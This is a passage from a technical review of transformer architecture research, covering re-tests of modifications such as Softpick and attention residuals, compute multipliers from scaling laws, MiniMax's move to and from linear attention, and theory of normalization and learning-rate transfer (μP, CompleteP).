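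But their average losses don't match their per-task losses. They write that scores on the other eleven benchmarks fell by 3 to 8 points each. Together with the drop on LAMBADA, that would lower the average by 6 to 11 points, not 16. For SSMax, they describe losses of 1.4 to 2.5 points on nearly every task and no sharp drop on any, which cannot produce an average loss of 6.2.

The evaluation may have caused some of the drop in benchmark accuracy. Sigmoid attention and SSMax both have the sequence length n in their formulas. The training and validation sequences were 1,024 tokens long, but benchmark questions are usually much shorter. If the code uses the actual length, a 100-token question makes sigmoid attention's weights about ten times larger than at the same position in training. SSMax multiplies scores by the logarithm of n, which would fall by only a third, and SSMax also lost much less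 accuracy. This explanation is an inference from the formulas, and nobody seems to have tested it. Measuring both models' loss on short texts would be an easy check.

If the code follows the implementation notes, SSMax also began training with scores at least eight times too large. Its multiplier starts at about 8.2 in the notes, which Zhao and colleagues consider equivalent to the baseline's scaling because 1/8.2 is close to 0.125. But the baseline multiplies its scores by 0.125.

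The 2021 results provide better evidence for the gap. Transparent attention, which adds weighted connections between layers, raised the loss by only 0.036, but it lowered the SuperGLUE score by 17 points and the XSum score by two fifths, while translation improved slightly. Narang and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on these tasks, so a mismatch in text length is a less likely explanation.

Such cases seem to be exceptions. Across all the variants tested, the rank correlation between perplexity and task performance was 0.87 for SuperGLUE, 0.80 for XSum and 0.69 for WebQuestions. Researchers can evidently use loss to filter out most of the clearly bad modifications, though they will miss a few.

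Loss is much less useful for choosing between good modifications. Zhao and colleagues retrained their baseline on different hardware, and the two runs differed by 0.015 in loss but only 0.01 points in average accuracy. QK-norm improved loss by 0.012 and Softpick by 0.008, both less than the difference in loss between the two baseline runs.

### The check at 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues then tried to train 13 of their configurations at 3 billion parameters, again on about 23 billion tokens. Ten runs finished: the baseline, seven promising modifications, and two modifications that had failed at the smaller size. The seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The other two, attention residuals and sigmoid attention, scored 6.7 and 18 points below it.

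The baseline was run only once, so an unlucky seed may have inflated the seven gains, but it probably doesn't explain them entirely. If runs at this size are about as noisy as runs at 1.2 billion parameters, the baseline result would have to be more than four standard deviations too low to account for the full gains.

The ranking of the seven modifications changed a lot between the two sizes. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and the combination of QK-norm and GeGLU rose from sixth to first. The rank correlation was −0.27, which is compatible with chance. The modifications may all be about equally good. If they were, and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the gap between the highest and lowest would typically be almost 0.6 points. The actual gap was 0.7 points at the smaller size and 0.8 at the larger.

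Training diverged for HybridNorm, SSMax and hyper-connections, so none of them produced a usable model. HybridNorm is the most informative case because it was one of the two improvements that Zhao and colleagues had considered significant. They tried it with three seeds, and all three runs failed between steps 2,800 and 3,500, soon after the learning rate peaked. A lower learning rate might have prevented this, but the learning rate was fixed by the shared recipe.

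### The objection that nobody tuned the modifications

Both studies used roughly the same training settings for every modification. Zhao and colleagues defend this by arguing that tuning each modification separately would bring back the unequal effort that makes inventors' own comparisons unreliable. This is a reasonable choice, but it means the studies tested whether a modification helps when a developer adds it to an existing training setup and changes nothing else. They did not test whether it can help with settings chosen to suit it.

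Narang and colleagues argued that a useful modification should not be very sensitive to its settings. They also thought that if tuning were the main problem, at least some modifications would have worked well with the default settings by chance, but very few helped.

They tested the objection on the Universal Transformer, which applies one block repeatedly. Only two of the 25 configurations did better than their first attempt. The best one reduced the loss from 2.40 to 2.265 by cutting the number of repetitions from 16 to 2 and slightly enlarging the model. The baseline had a loss of 2.182 after the same amount of training, so the Universal Transformer was still worse after tuning. But tuning improved its loss by 0.135, more than twice SwiGLU's lead over the baseline at that point in training. Modifications that finished just behind the baseline could easily have finished ahead of it with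 better settings.

The shared training recipe probably put LayerScale at a disadvantage. Its learned factors start at 0.0001, so at first each layer contributes almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues suggest it may have trained too slowly to catch up within 23 billion tokens, but they did not try other starting values.

The tests also didn't cover the conditions some modifications were designed for. SSMax, for example, is meant for long texts, but these models processed only 1,024 tokens at a time.

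### Softpick

A re-test is informative about a published modification only if it implements that modification correctly. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code for the re-test. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct. Such a check would have been useful for Softpick, the best performer in the 2026 study.

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, wanted to stop attention heads from putting large weights on an irrelevant first token, a habit that arises because softmax weights must add up to one. It comes with extremely large activations, which make it harder to store a model in low precision. For attention scores x, their function is

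Softpick(x)ᵢ = max(0, e^(xᵢ) − 1) / Σⱼ |e^(xⱼ) − 1|

A token with a negative score gets no weight but still counts in the denominator, so the model can continue to learn from it. Zhao and colleagues tested a different function:

max(0, softmax(x)ᵢ − 1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens being compared. They call this a variant from the original paper, but the formula there is different. For scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the published function gives weights of 0.73, 0.20, 0 and 0, while the re-tested one gives 0.39, 0, 0 and 0. When every score is 3, the published function averages the tokens evenly, while the re-tested one gives them all zero weight.

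The inventors' own results are also less favourable than the re-test's. Zuhri and colleagues found that Softpick roughly matched softmax at 340 million parameters. At 1.8 billion, Softpick's training loss was 0.12 higher than softmax's and it did worse on every benchmark, including LAMBADA, where its accuracy was 43.5% compared with 49.4% for softmax. They suspect that too many attention heads stopped producing any output. At the end of training, 21% of heads were inactive, compared with 9% in the smaller model. So the most successful modification in the 2026 study is a new one that shares a name with a published modification that had failed at a similar size.

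### Attention residuals and hyper-connections

In a standard transformer, the input to layer l is the sum of the token's embedding v₀ and the outputs v₁, v₂ and so on of all earlier layers. Attention residuals replace this sum with a weighted average:

hₗ = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ, with αᵢ = softmaxᵢ(wₗ · RMSNorm(vᵢ))

The learned vector wₗ works like an attention query but selects among earlier layers instead of earlier tokens. A version that uses fewer resources sums the outputs within groups of layers and selects among the groups.

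The Kimi Team's *Attention Residuals* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports gains on every benchmark it lists. In a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, the method raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 36.9 to 44.4, and the score on MMLU from 73.5 to 74.6. The baseline needed 25% more compute than the grouped version of the method to reach the same loss.

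Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found a loss 13% above the baseline's. They write that they checked their code against the original line by line and that a coding error can't explain the result. But their formula divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the vectors, and the original formula, as given in *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026), does not. At their smaller model size, the division makes the scores about 45 times smaller, so the model needs much larger values of wₗ to favour one layer over another. They also start wₗ at random values, while the original starts it at zero, according to *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026). The starting values probably matter little, since both versions begin close to an even average. The division could matter more, but nobody has tested how much of the higher loss it explains.

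Other groups have had mixed results. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the grouped version lowered the loss by about 0.017 in tests at 5 to 15 billion parameters, and was then used in the model. *Delta Attention Residuals* found the original method slightly worse than the baseline at about a billion parameters and worse again at 8 billion, though the researchers were proposing a competing method and so had a reason to look for weaknesses. The benefit may depend on a mixture of experts or on longer training, since Moonshot AI used a mixture of experts and trained on 60 times as many tokens as Zhao and colleagues did.

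The two studies of hyper-connections tested different designs. *Hyper-Connections* (2024) reports that four parallel residual paths raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 70.1 to 71.0. A modified mixture-of-experts model of similar total size often matched its baseline with half as many training tokens. Zhao and colleagues used two paths and left out the mixing at each layer's input, because their codebase gave the module no access to that input. Their result of −2.0 points applies to this simplified version and is only weak evidence about the published one.

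They attribute the disagreement partly to scale, but they wrongly say that the original gains came from a model with 671 billion parameters. The gains came from the two much smaller models. They also say that DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, uses hyper-connections. They seem to have confused it with DeepSeek-V4, which uses a repaired form of hyper-connections.

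## Whether small-scale results hold at larger scale

Developers usually test a modification on small models and then have to guess its effect in a large one, and the guess can easily be wrong. Tao and colleagues found that QK-norm lowered loss at 190 million parameters but not at 760 million. Zhao and colleagues' ranking of seven modifications changed a lot between 1.2 billion and 3 billion parameters.

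### How a compute multiplier changes with scale

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a model's loss falls as its size, training data or compute grows. For compute C, the usual form is the curve that ArchSpace fits, written here with a for the coefficient and α for the exponent:

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−α)

The reducible loss, aC^(−α), is the part that more compute can remove. With α = 0.05, ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. On logarithmic axes, the reducible loss is a straight line. The coefficient a sets the line's height and the exponent α sets its slope. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) reports that laws of the same form hold across deep architectures and datasets, but with different exponents.

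A modification can lower a, change α, or do both. Suppose the modified model's reducible loss is a′C^(−α′) and both models approach the same L∞. To match a modified model that used compute C, the baseline needs an amount of compute B such that

aB^(−α) = a′C^(−α′)

Solving for B and dividing by C gives the compute multiplier:

B/C = (a/a′)^(1/α) · C^(α′/α − 1)

If the modification doesn't change α, the second factor is 1 and the multiplier is the same at every scale, so one careful small-scale test is enough to measure it. Tiny differences in loss matter because of the first factor. With α = 0.05, lowering a by 1% reduces loss as much as using 22% more compute.

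If α is 0.050 and α′ is 0.055, the multiplier grows by a factor of 1.26 with every tenfold increase in compute. If such a modification matches the baseline at 10¹⁹ operations, the baseline would need about four times as much compute to match it at 10²⁵. But a researcher who tested it at 10¹⁷ would find it harmful, because there the baseline needs only 63% of the modified model's compute. Conversely, if α′ is 0.045, a modification that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁹ operations halves it at 10²⁵.

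Measuring the exponents accurately enough is hard. Over a hundredfold range of compute, the difference between exponents of 0.050 and 0.055 changes the ratio between the two reducible losses by only 2.3%. If the reducible loss is about 1, the losses change by 0.023 relative to each other, which is not much more than the 0.015 difference between Zhao and colleagues' two runs of the same baseline on different hardware. An error of 0.001 in either direction in the measured α′ means the predicted growth over six orders of magnitude could be anywhere from 3 to 5.2 times.

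### An early comparison of architectures

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models at Google and DeepMind to find out whether different architectures scale alike. They used the same text and the same number of training steps throughout. These are some of their losses on held-out text:

| Architecture | 16–27 million parameters | 210–257 million | 2.2–2.9 billion |
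|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.47 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gated linear units | 2.35 | 1.71 | 1.49 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 2.37 | 1.70 | 1.45 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.55 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 2.50 | 1.95 | 1.75 |

The Evolved Transformer, found by an automated search, was slightly ahead of the standard transformer at the smallest size but 0.06 behind at the largest. Lightweight convolutions, which mix only nearby tokens, nearly matched the standard transformer at the smallest size but were far behind at the largest. The lead of gated linear units shrank from 0.12 to zero, although the smallest gated model also had about 60% more parameters than its baseline.

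The Performer, an early form of linear attention, did worst of the designs meant to save compute. Going from 224 to 739 million parameters lowered its loss by about 3%, compared with 8% for the standard transformer.

Loss also predicted other abilities poorly when architectures differed a lot. An MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention in the input stack with a fixed learned mixing of positions, reached a loss of 1.61 at 2.9 billion parameters, the same as a standard transformer a quarter of that size. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the transformer scored 86.4 and the Mixer 57.3.

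Tay and colleagues concluded that the standard transformer scales best, but their estimates of how quickly each architecture improves with scale are rough. They trained every model for the same number of steps, regardless of how much text would have suited its size, and warned that they had scaled the largest Switch Transformer poorly. Their finding that the ranking of architectures changes with scale is better supported than these estimates.

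### How much past progress depended on scale

If some modifications help more as compute increases, then some of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas may come from a few old ones that became more useful as models grew. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

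They began with ablations on a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, measuring how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each part of the block instead of after | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD, which uses one learning rate for all parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU in the feed-forward layers | 1.17 |
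| RMSNorm instead of the older LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

These gains are far too small to explain a factor of 22,000, and they did not multiply when combined. Gundlach and colleagues undid four of the changes together to get a "retro" transformer similar to the 2017 original. Multiplying the separate results predicts that the modern version is 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but fitted scaling curves gave only 1.33. Individual training curves give 2.7, so much of the shortfall may come from the method of measurement.

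They then trained the modern transformer, the retro transformer and an LSTM at a range of sizes, tuning the learning rate for each design. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM 20.5 million. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore grew with scale, from 7.9 times at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29 times at a reducible loss of 2.5. According to the multiplier formula, it should grow by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in compute.

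The other scale-dependent change is to how developers divide compute between parameters and training data, not to the architecture. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on more parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found, with a model called Chinchilla, that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of switching from the first rule to the second. Their formula gives a multiplier of about 1.0 at 10¹⁹ operations and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²², so a test at the smaller budget would have shown little or no benefit.

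Finally, they extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for compute budgets in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352 |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| All scale-independent changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

Gundlach and colleagues measured each change's share of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, because the gains multiply together. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, and the move to transformers alone makes up 72%. At 10¹⁶ operations, the same set of innovations might give a total gain of only about 20 times.

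### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments support the claim that transformers scale better than this LSTM over the range tested. The estimate of 3,360 is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from a research institute, points out that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the data.

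In a sensitivity analysis by Gundlach and colleagues, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860 as the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents varies from 25% smaller to 25% larger than they measured, with the loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed. Scale-dependent changes account for most of the total in either case. According to the forum comment *I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data*, the total was 6,930 in an earlier version of the paper.

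The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. In training, its gradients reached back only 32 tokens, while the transformer could use all 128 tokens of a sequence. This limit might hurt a larger LSTM more than a small one, which would exaggerate the difference in slope. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might improve the LSTM's scaling, and that they found very little earlier work on the question.

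The distinction between scale-dependent and scale-independent changes is also less clear than the summary suggests. Gundlach and colleagues treat the exponents of the modern and retro transformers, 0.093 and 0.089, as practically equal. But if the difference is real, the formula implies that the modern transformer's advantage nearly doubles between 10¹⁶ and 1.3 × 10²² operations. Their reported margins of error are at most 0.001, so they can't simply dismiss the difference as noise in the fit.

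Mixture of experts may also have been misclassified. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it and assumed a constant multiplier of 2, based on earlier studies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a follow-up from August 2026, cites two studies in which the gain increases with compute. The estimated multiplier is 7 at 10²² operations in one study and 20 at 10²⁰ in the other. The estimates are far apart, but if either is roughly right, even more of the progress depended on scale than Gundlach and colleagues thought.

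Better training data is a rival explanation for the missing progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. Six years of changes to the model recipe raised average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks as much as using 3.7 times the compute would, and six years of better data raised them as much as using 12 times the compute. This fits with the small gains in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, which used one dataset and so could not measure the effect of data.

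Patel and Han suspect that work on models mattered mainly because it made large training runs possible, for example by preventing exploding gradients. A small model that trains smoothly without such a change will show little benefit from it. The gains from data might also shrink in larger models, which have more capacity to spare for low-quality text.

The experiments make it likely that the move from LSTMs to transformers favoured large scales, but the evidence isn't conclusive because it is extrapolated from models with under 30 million parameters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nonetheless describes it as conclusively shown that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large scales.

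Whatever the exact numbers, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs. It doesn't improve at all compared with standard transformers of the same generation, because Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant multiplier of 2. Similarly, a modification can have a large multiplier against an old baseline but offer no gain over the model that a developer would otherwise train.

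### Why MiniMax adopted linear attention

The Chinese company MiniMax tested a small-scale result at unusually high cost. In January 2025 it released MiniMax-Text-01, a model with 456 billion parameters that uses 45.9 billion of them for each token. The model's technical report, *MiniMax-01* (2025), explains that the company wanted to process texts of a million tokens or more. With softmax attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens.

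Linear attention leaves out the softmax. Its running memory is a matrix S, which the model updates at each token t using the key k and the value v, and reads using the query q:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

oₜᵀ = qₜᵀSₜ

The computation required for linear attention grows only in proportion to the text's length, but everything the model may use later has to fit into a matrix of fixed size. MiniMax used a fast implementation called lightning attention in seven of every eight layers and kept softmax attention in the eighth.

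Before making this decision, the company trained models with softmax attention, lightning attention and the hybrid at sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens. Pure lightning attention did about as well as softmax on most tasks but was poor at finding a single planted fact in a long text. The hybrid fixed this and did better than softmax. At 3 billion parameters, it scored 98.0 on the planted-fact test, while hybrids with sliding-window attention (where most layers see only the most recent tokens) scored between 41 and 58.

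MiniMax then compared softmax and hybrid versions of a mixture of experts with 28 billion parameters, training each on a trillion tokens. The hybrid won on six of eight benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Softmax | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 28.2 | 32.2 |
| DROP (reasoning over paragraphs) | 27.4 | 29.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 49.3 | 49.5 |
| CMMLU (the same in Chinese) | 47.3 | 46.0 |
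| MATH (competition problems) | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 18.8 | 18.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 65.6 | 67.5 |

Few developers test a modification this thoroughly, and most would probably have adopted the hybrid on these results. But the scaling laws contained one warning sign. MiniMax fitted curves without a separate L∞ and got an exponent of 0.0798 for softmax and 0.0763 for the hybrid. The company emphasized that the hybrid had the lower loss at equal compute, but under the multiplier formula, those exponents imply that its advantage shrinks by about 10% with every tenfold increase in compute.

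Much of this shrinkage may come from how the computation needed for attention changes with model width. All the test models read 8,192 tokens at a time. By MiniMax's formulas, the softmax model needs roughly 2.6 times as many operations per token as the hybrid when its vectors have 512 numbers, but only 1.3 times as many when they have 4,096. A small test at a fixed text length therefore overstates the hybrid's advantage at larger scale, although larger models would regain that advantage with much longer texts.

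MiniMax also argued on theoretical grounds that the hybrid retrieves well because lightning attention carries forward a larger state than softmax attention. When softmax attention is written as a step-by-step update, its state has size d, the width of the model, while lightning attention's state has size d²/h, where h is the number of heads. But this comparison leaves out the keys and values of earlier tokens, which softmax attention keeps and can reread exactly.

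### Why M2 returned to full attention

In October 2025, MiniMax released M2, which uses softmax attention in every layer (full attention). Haohai Sun, who led its pretraining, explained why in a post, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Small hybrid models had looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time. At larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at complex multi-hop reasoning, in which a model must combine several pieces of information to reach an answer.

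The team developed new measures for this weakness and adjusted the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. They did not know whether those measures would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses they had not looked for. Finding out would have required large experiments, because getting a statistically significant result on harder tasks takes far more compute.

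Other problems had nothing to do with benchmark scores:

- During reinforcement learning on M1, MiniMax's previous model, the team ran into serious problems with numerical precision.
- Linear attention needs more precise number formats than softmax attention to store its running memory, which takes away some of the savings.
- Techniques that make full attention cheaper to serve, such as reusing earlier computations when a conversation continues, did not yet work well with it.

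Linear attention should in theory need less compute than standard attention once the context reaches a few thousand tokens, but Sun thought the software was not good enough to achieve this in practice. He expected the engineering problems to be solvable.

MiniMax also tried to convert an existing model to a hybrid with sliding windows by training it further. Performance got noticeably worse as texts grew longer. The team's explanation was that the attention heads that retrieve distant information develop early in pretraining, and later training hardly changes them.

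The post is valuable because companies rarely publish failed experiments, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. It includes neither scores for the multi-hop deficit nor the model size at which the deficit appeared. No published pair of large models differs only in attention. M2 came out nine months after Text-01 and differs from it in many other ways. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* lists 229.9 billion parameters for M2, with 9.8 billion active for each token, and training on software-engineering tasks.

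Many readers nevertheless took the post as proof that efficient attention does not work. tscholak, whose team builds hybrid models, objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025) that MiniMax had not claimed this. Sun had written that the company was still working on efficient attention. By May 2026, MiniMax was preparing a model called M3 with a new sparse attention mechanism, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*.

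Other developers did not go back to full attention. Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and Xiaomi's MiMo combine full attention with sliding windows, and DeepSeek-V4 lets each query attend to a selection of compressed entries. These examples suggest that MiniMax's failed conversion is weak evidence about models that use sliding windows from the start. They don't refute MiniMax's finding about linear attention, because sliding windows and sparse selection still use softmax and keep separate entries for tokens or groups of tokens. The other developers may also have accepted a loss in quality that MiniMax would not, or failed to measure it.

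### What developers can extrapolate

Developers can most reliably predict the loss of a larger version of the same design, trained on the same kind of data with well-chosen settings. Gundlach and colleagues' curves fit their results closely, with R² values of at least 0.98, but a good fit within the tested range doesn't guarantee a good prediction beyond it.

Predictions based on small models have failed in practice. Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size was wrong partly because they had experimented on small models, left some parameters out of their counts and always warmed up the learning rate over the same number of steps. MiniMax fitted established scaling laws to mixture-of-experts models with 44 million to 1.2 billion active parameters and found the predictions less reliable at 9.3 billion. It then added a term to the formula to account for the interaction between parameters and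 tokens.

Exponents from different studies are not comparable either. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 for a modern transformer, close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that another group found with the same tokenizer and slightly different data. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different data. A developer who takes the baseline's exponent from one paper and the modification's from another could easily predict an enormous gain that doesn't exist.

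Choosing between two designs also requires much more accurate predictions than planning a training run. A developer who wants to know roughly how good a large model will be can tolerate a 1% error in the predicted reducible loss, but an error of that size can hide the whole gain from a useful modification.

Testing at several sizes helps, because a multiplier that stays steady across them is some evidence that a gain will hold at larger sizes. Such tests can still miss a problem that appears suddenly, like HybridNorm's divergence at 3 billion parameters.

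Developers are worst at predicting abilities that they don't measure in small models, or that small models don't have yet. In MiniMax's comparison at 28 billion parameters, both designs solved fewer than 7% of the MATH problems. Developers can learn little from scores that low about how either design will handle long chains of reasoning once the model is good enough to attempt them.

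## What theory predicts about stability and step size

Researchers can calculate some effects of an architectural change before training. The best-developed calculations concern whether the numbers inside a deep network stay at a workable size and how far each training step moves them.

### How signals grow with depth

For a branch F, which is an attention or feed-forward layer, a residual connection computes

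xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + F(xₗ)

Before training, the weights are random, so the branch's output is practically uncorrelated with its input and their variances add. If the branch's output has the same variance as its input, every block doubles the variance. After 48 blocks, the variance has grown by a factor of 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion), and a typical entry of the vector has grown by a factor of 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million). Gradients pass through the same blocks in reverse and grow in much the same way.

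One remedy is to multiply each branch's output by 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks. This divides the variance that a branch adds by L, so each block multiplies the total by only 1 + 1/L. Over the whole network the growth is

(1 + 1/L)^L

For 48 blocks this is 2.69, and it never exceeds e, about 2.72, however deep the network is. The calculation is reliable only at the start of training, because the branches later become correlated with their inputs.

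### Normalization before or after the addition

Transformers usually control this growth with normalization. The original design normalizes after each addition (post-norm), which resets the size of the vectors. Llama-style models normalize the input to each branch instead (pre-norm), so the residual vector can still grow. But each branch receives an input of standard size, however large the residual vector has become, and adds roughly the same variance, so the growth is linear instead of exponential. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved this for a simplified pre-norm transformer in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*. After l layers, the expected squared length of a vector with d entries is between (1 + l/2)d and (1 + 3l/2)d. After 48 layers, that is 25 to 73 times d.

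Post-norm has a problem with its gradients, although it looks safer by this measure. Normalization divides the gradient passing back through it by roughly the length of its input vector. In a pre-norm model, the vector that reaches the final normalization gets longer with depth, so the gradients shrink as 1/√L. In a post-norm model, that vector's length doesn't depend on depth, so the gradients near the output stay large. Xiong and colleagues checked this in untrained models with 6 to 14 layers in each stack. As layers were added, the gradient of the last feed-forward layer stayed around 1.6 with post-norm and shrank with pre-norm.

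Large gradients near the output may make big early steps dangerous, which would explain why the original transformer needed a warm-up, a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of training. It also suggests that pre-norm models can do without one. On a German-to-English translation task, post-norm scored about 34 BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations) with warm-up and 8.45 without it. With only 500 warm-up steps, it scored 31.16 at a peak learning rate of 0.0005 and 2.77 at 0.001. Pre-norm scored about 34 without warm-up.

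Pre-norm also trained faster on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. It reached the same loss in about 500,000 updates, compared with 700,000 for post-norm, although one sentence in the paper reverses these figures. Part of this advantage came from training pre-norm at three times the learning rate, a rate at which post-norm diverged.

The prediction about warm-up was correct, but the explanation for it may be wrong. Adam largely cancels the scale of the gradients, so a large gradient doesn't necessarily produce a large step. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes a rival explanation, that post-norm models depend more on their residual branches than pre-norm models do, so the same change in weights shifts their output further. According to the survey, a method based on this explanation made post-norm models converge reliably and perform better than pre-norm ones.

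### Choosing the learning rate for a wider model

Developers would like to tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one, but this often fails with standard settings. In an experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate for a small image classifier shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. The paper's remedy is the maximal update parametrization (μP), a set of rules for initial weights and learning rates meant to make each training step change a layer's output by about the same amount at any width.

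The rule for Adam follows from a short calculation. One output of a hidden layer with n inputs is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Random initial weights are independent of the inputs, so the terms partly cancel and their sum grows only as √n. Initial weights of size 1/√n therefore keep y at a constant size. An update is different, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to that weight's input. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, in a direction set by the sign of the gradient. For the input that produced the gradient, the output changes by about

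|Δy| ≈ η(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

These terms all have the same sign, so their sum grows in proportion to n, and η has to fall as 1/n to keep Δy constant. Increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 therefore requires a learning rate 16 times smaller in the hidden layers.

A wider model does not have more inputs to its embedding layer, so if the learning rate were lowered for the whole model, the word vectors would hardly learn. μP also divides the dot product of queries and keys in attention by d instead of the usual √d. Dividing by √d is appropriate when queries and keys are independent, but training makes them correlated, so their dot product grows as d.

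*Tensor Programs V* tested the method by tuning a small model and copying its settings to a larger one:

| Larger model | Small model | Measure | With copied settings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 40 million parameters | 4 million | BLEU (higher is better) | 35.33 | 35.00, tuned directly with equal compute |
| Translation, 211 million | 15 million | BLEU | 26.34 | 25.69, best of three direct searches |
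| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | Loss | 1.683 | 1.731, published settings |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | Loss | 1.98 | 2.03, original settings |

Copying settings without μP made training diverge in the first three cases. For GPT-3, tuning used 7% as much compute as the final training run.

The GPT-3 result is the most impressive but the least controlled. The baseline used a different position encoding by mistake. It also trained in 16-bit precision, while the μP model used 32-bit because it had often diverged in 16-bit, so the comparison combines the effects of three changes. Benchmark results were mixed. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the μP model scored 72.0% without examples in the prompt, compared with 66.7% for the baseline. On LAMBADA with examples, it scored 74.7%, compared with 77.1% for the baseline.

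The theory gives no rule for transferring settings that control overfitting, such as weight decay, because they depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. Transfer across depth worked only for pre-norm transformers, and the best spread of the initial weights still changed with depth.

### Extending the rule to depth

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, looked for a rule that also covers depth. They multiplied each branch's output by L^(−α). By the same argument as before, the variance then grows by a factor of (1 + L^(−2α))^L, which stays bounded as depth increases only if α is at least 1/2. Both 1/2 and 1 meet this condition, so it can't be used to choose between them. Earlier theorists had favoured 1/2 and argued that no value of α would let settings transfer across depth.

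In models with 2 to 128 layers, the best learning rate stayed the same only with α = 1, a rule that Dey and colleagues call CompleteP. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, in a normal shape and in a very deep and narrow one:

| Rule | Loss, 32 layers | Loss, 179 layers |
|---|---|---|
| μP without a depth rule | 2.302 | 2.386 |
| α = 1/2 | 2.326 | 2.417 |
| α = 1 (CompleteP) | 2.286 | 2.330 |

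CompleteP used 11.8% less compute than μP alone at 32 layers and 34.4% less at 179 layers. The 1/√L rule from the variance calculation did worse than no depth rule. These were pre-norm models, which already avoid exponential growth, so smaller signals helped them less.

Dey and colleagues explain this by how a branch learns. Suppose a branch multiplies its input by two weights in a row. When training changes both weights, the change in their product has two parts: one is linear in the weight changes, and the other comes from multiplying those changes together. The ratio of the second part to the first scales as L^(α−1). With α = 1, this factor is 1 at every depth. With α = 1/2, it is 1/√L, which is eight times smaller at 128 layers than at 2. Deep models then learn almost as if their branches were linear in their weights, so a learning rate tuned on a shallow model suits them poorly.

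Dey and colleagues formulated the condition after seeing α = 1 perform best, so it is an explanation after the fact. Their theory also assumes a fixed amount of training text, whereas developers usually train bigger models on more text. When Dey and colleagues scaled up the text with the model, the choice of learning rate mattered much less under every rule, though CompleteP still gave the lowest loss.

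### Weight decay and the assumptions behind μP

The calculation behind μP depends on updates staying aligned with a layer's inputs while the weights still behave like random ones. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured whether this holds during training. They start from an identity:

relative change in output = alignment ratio × relative change in weights

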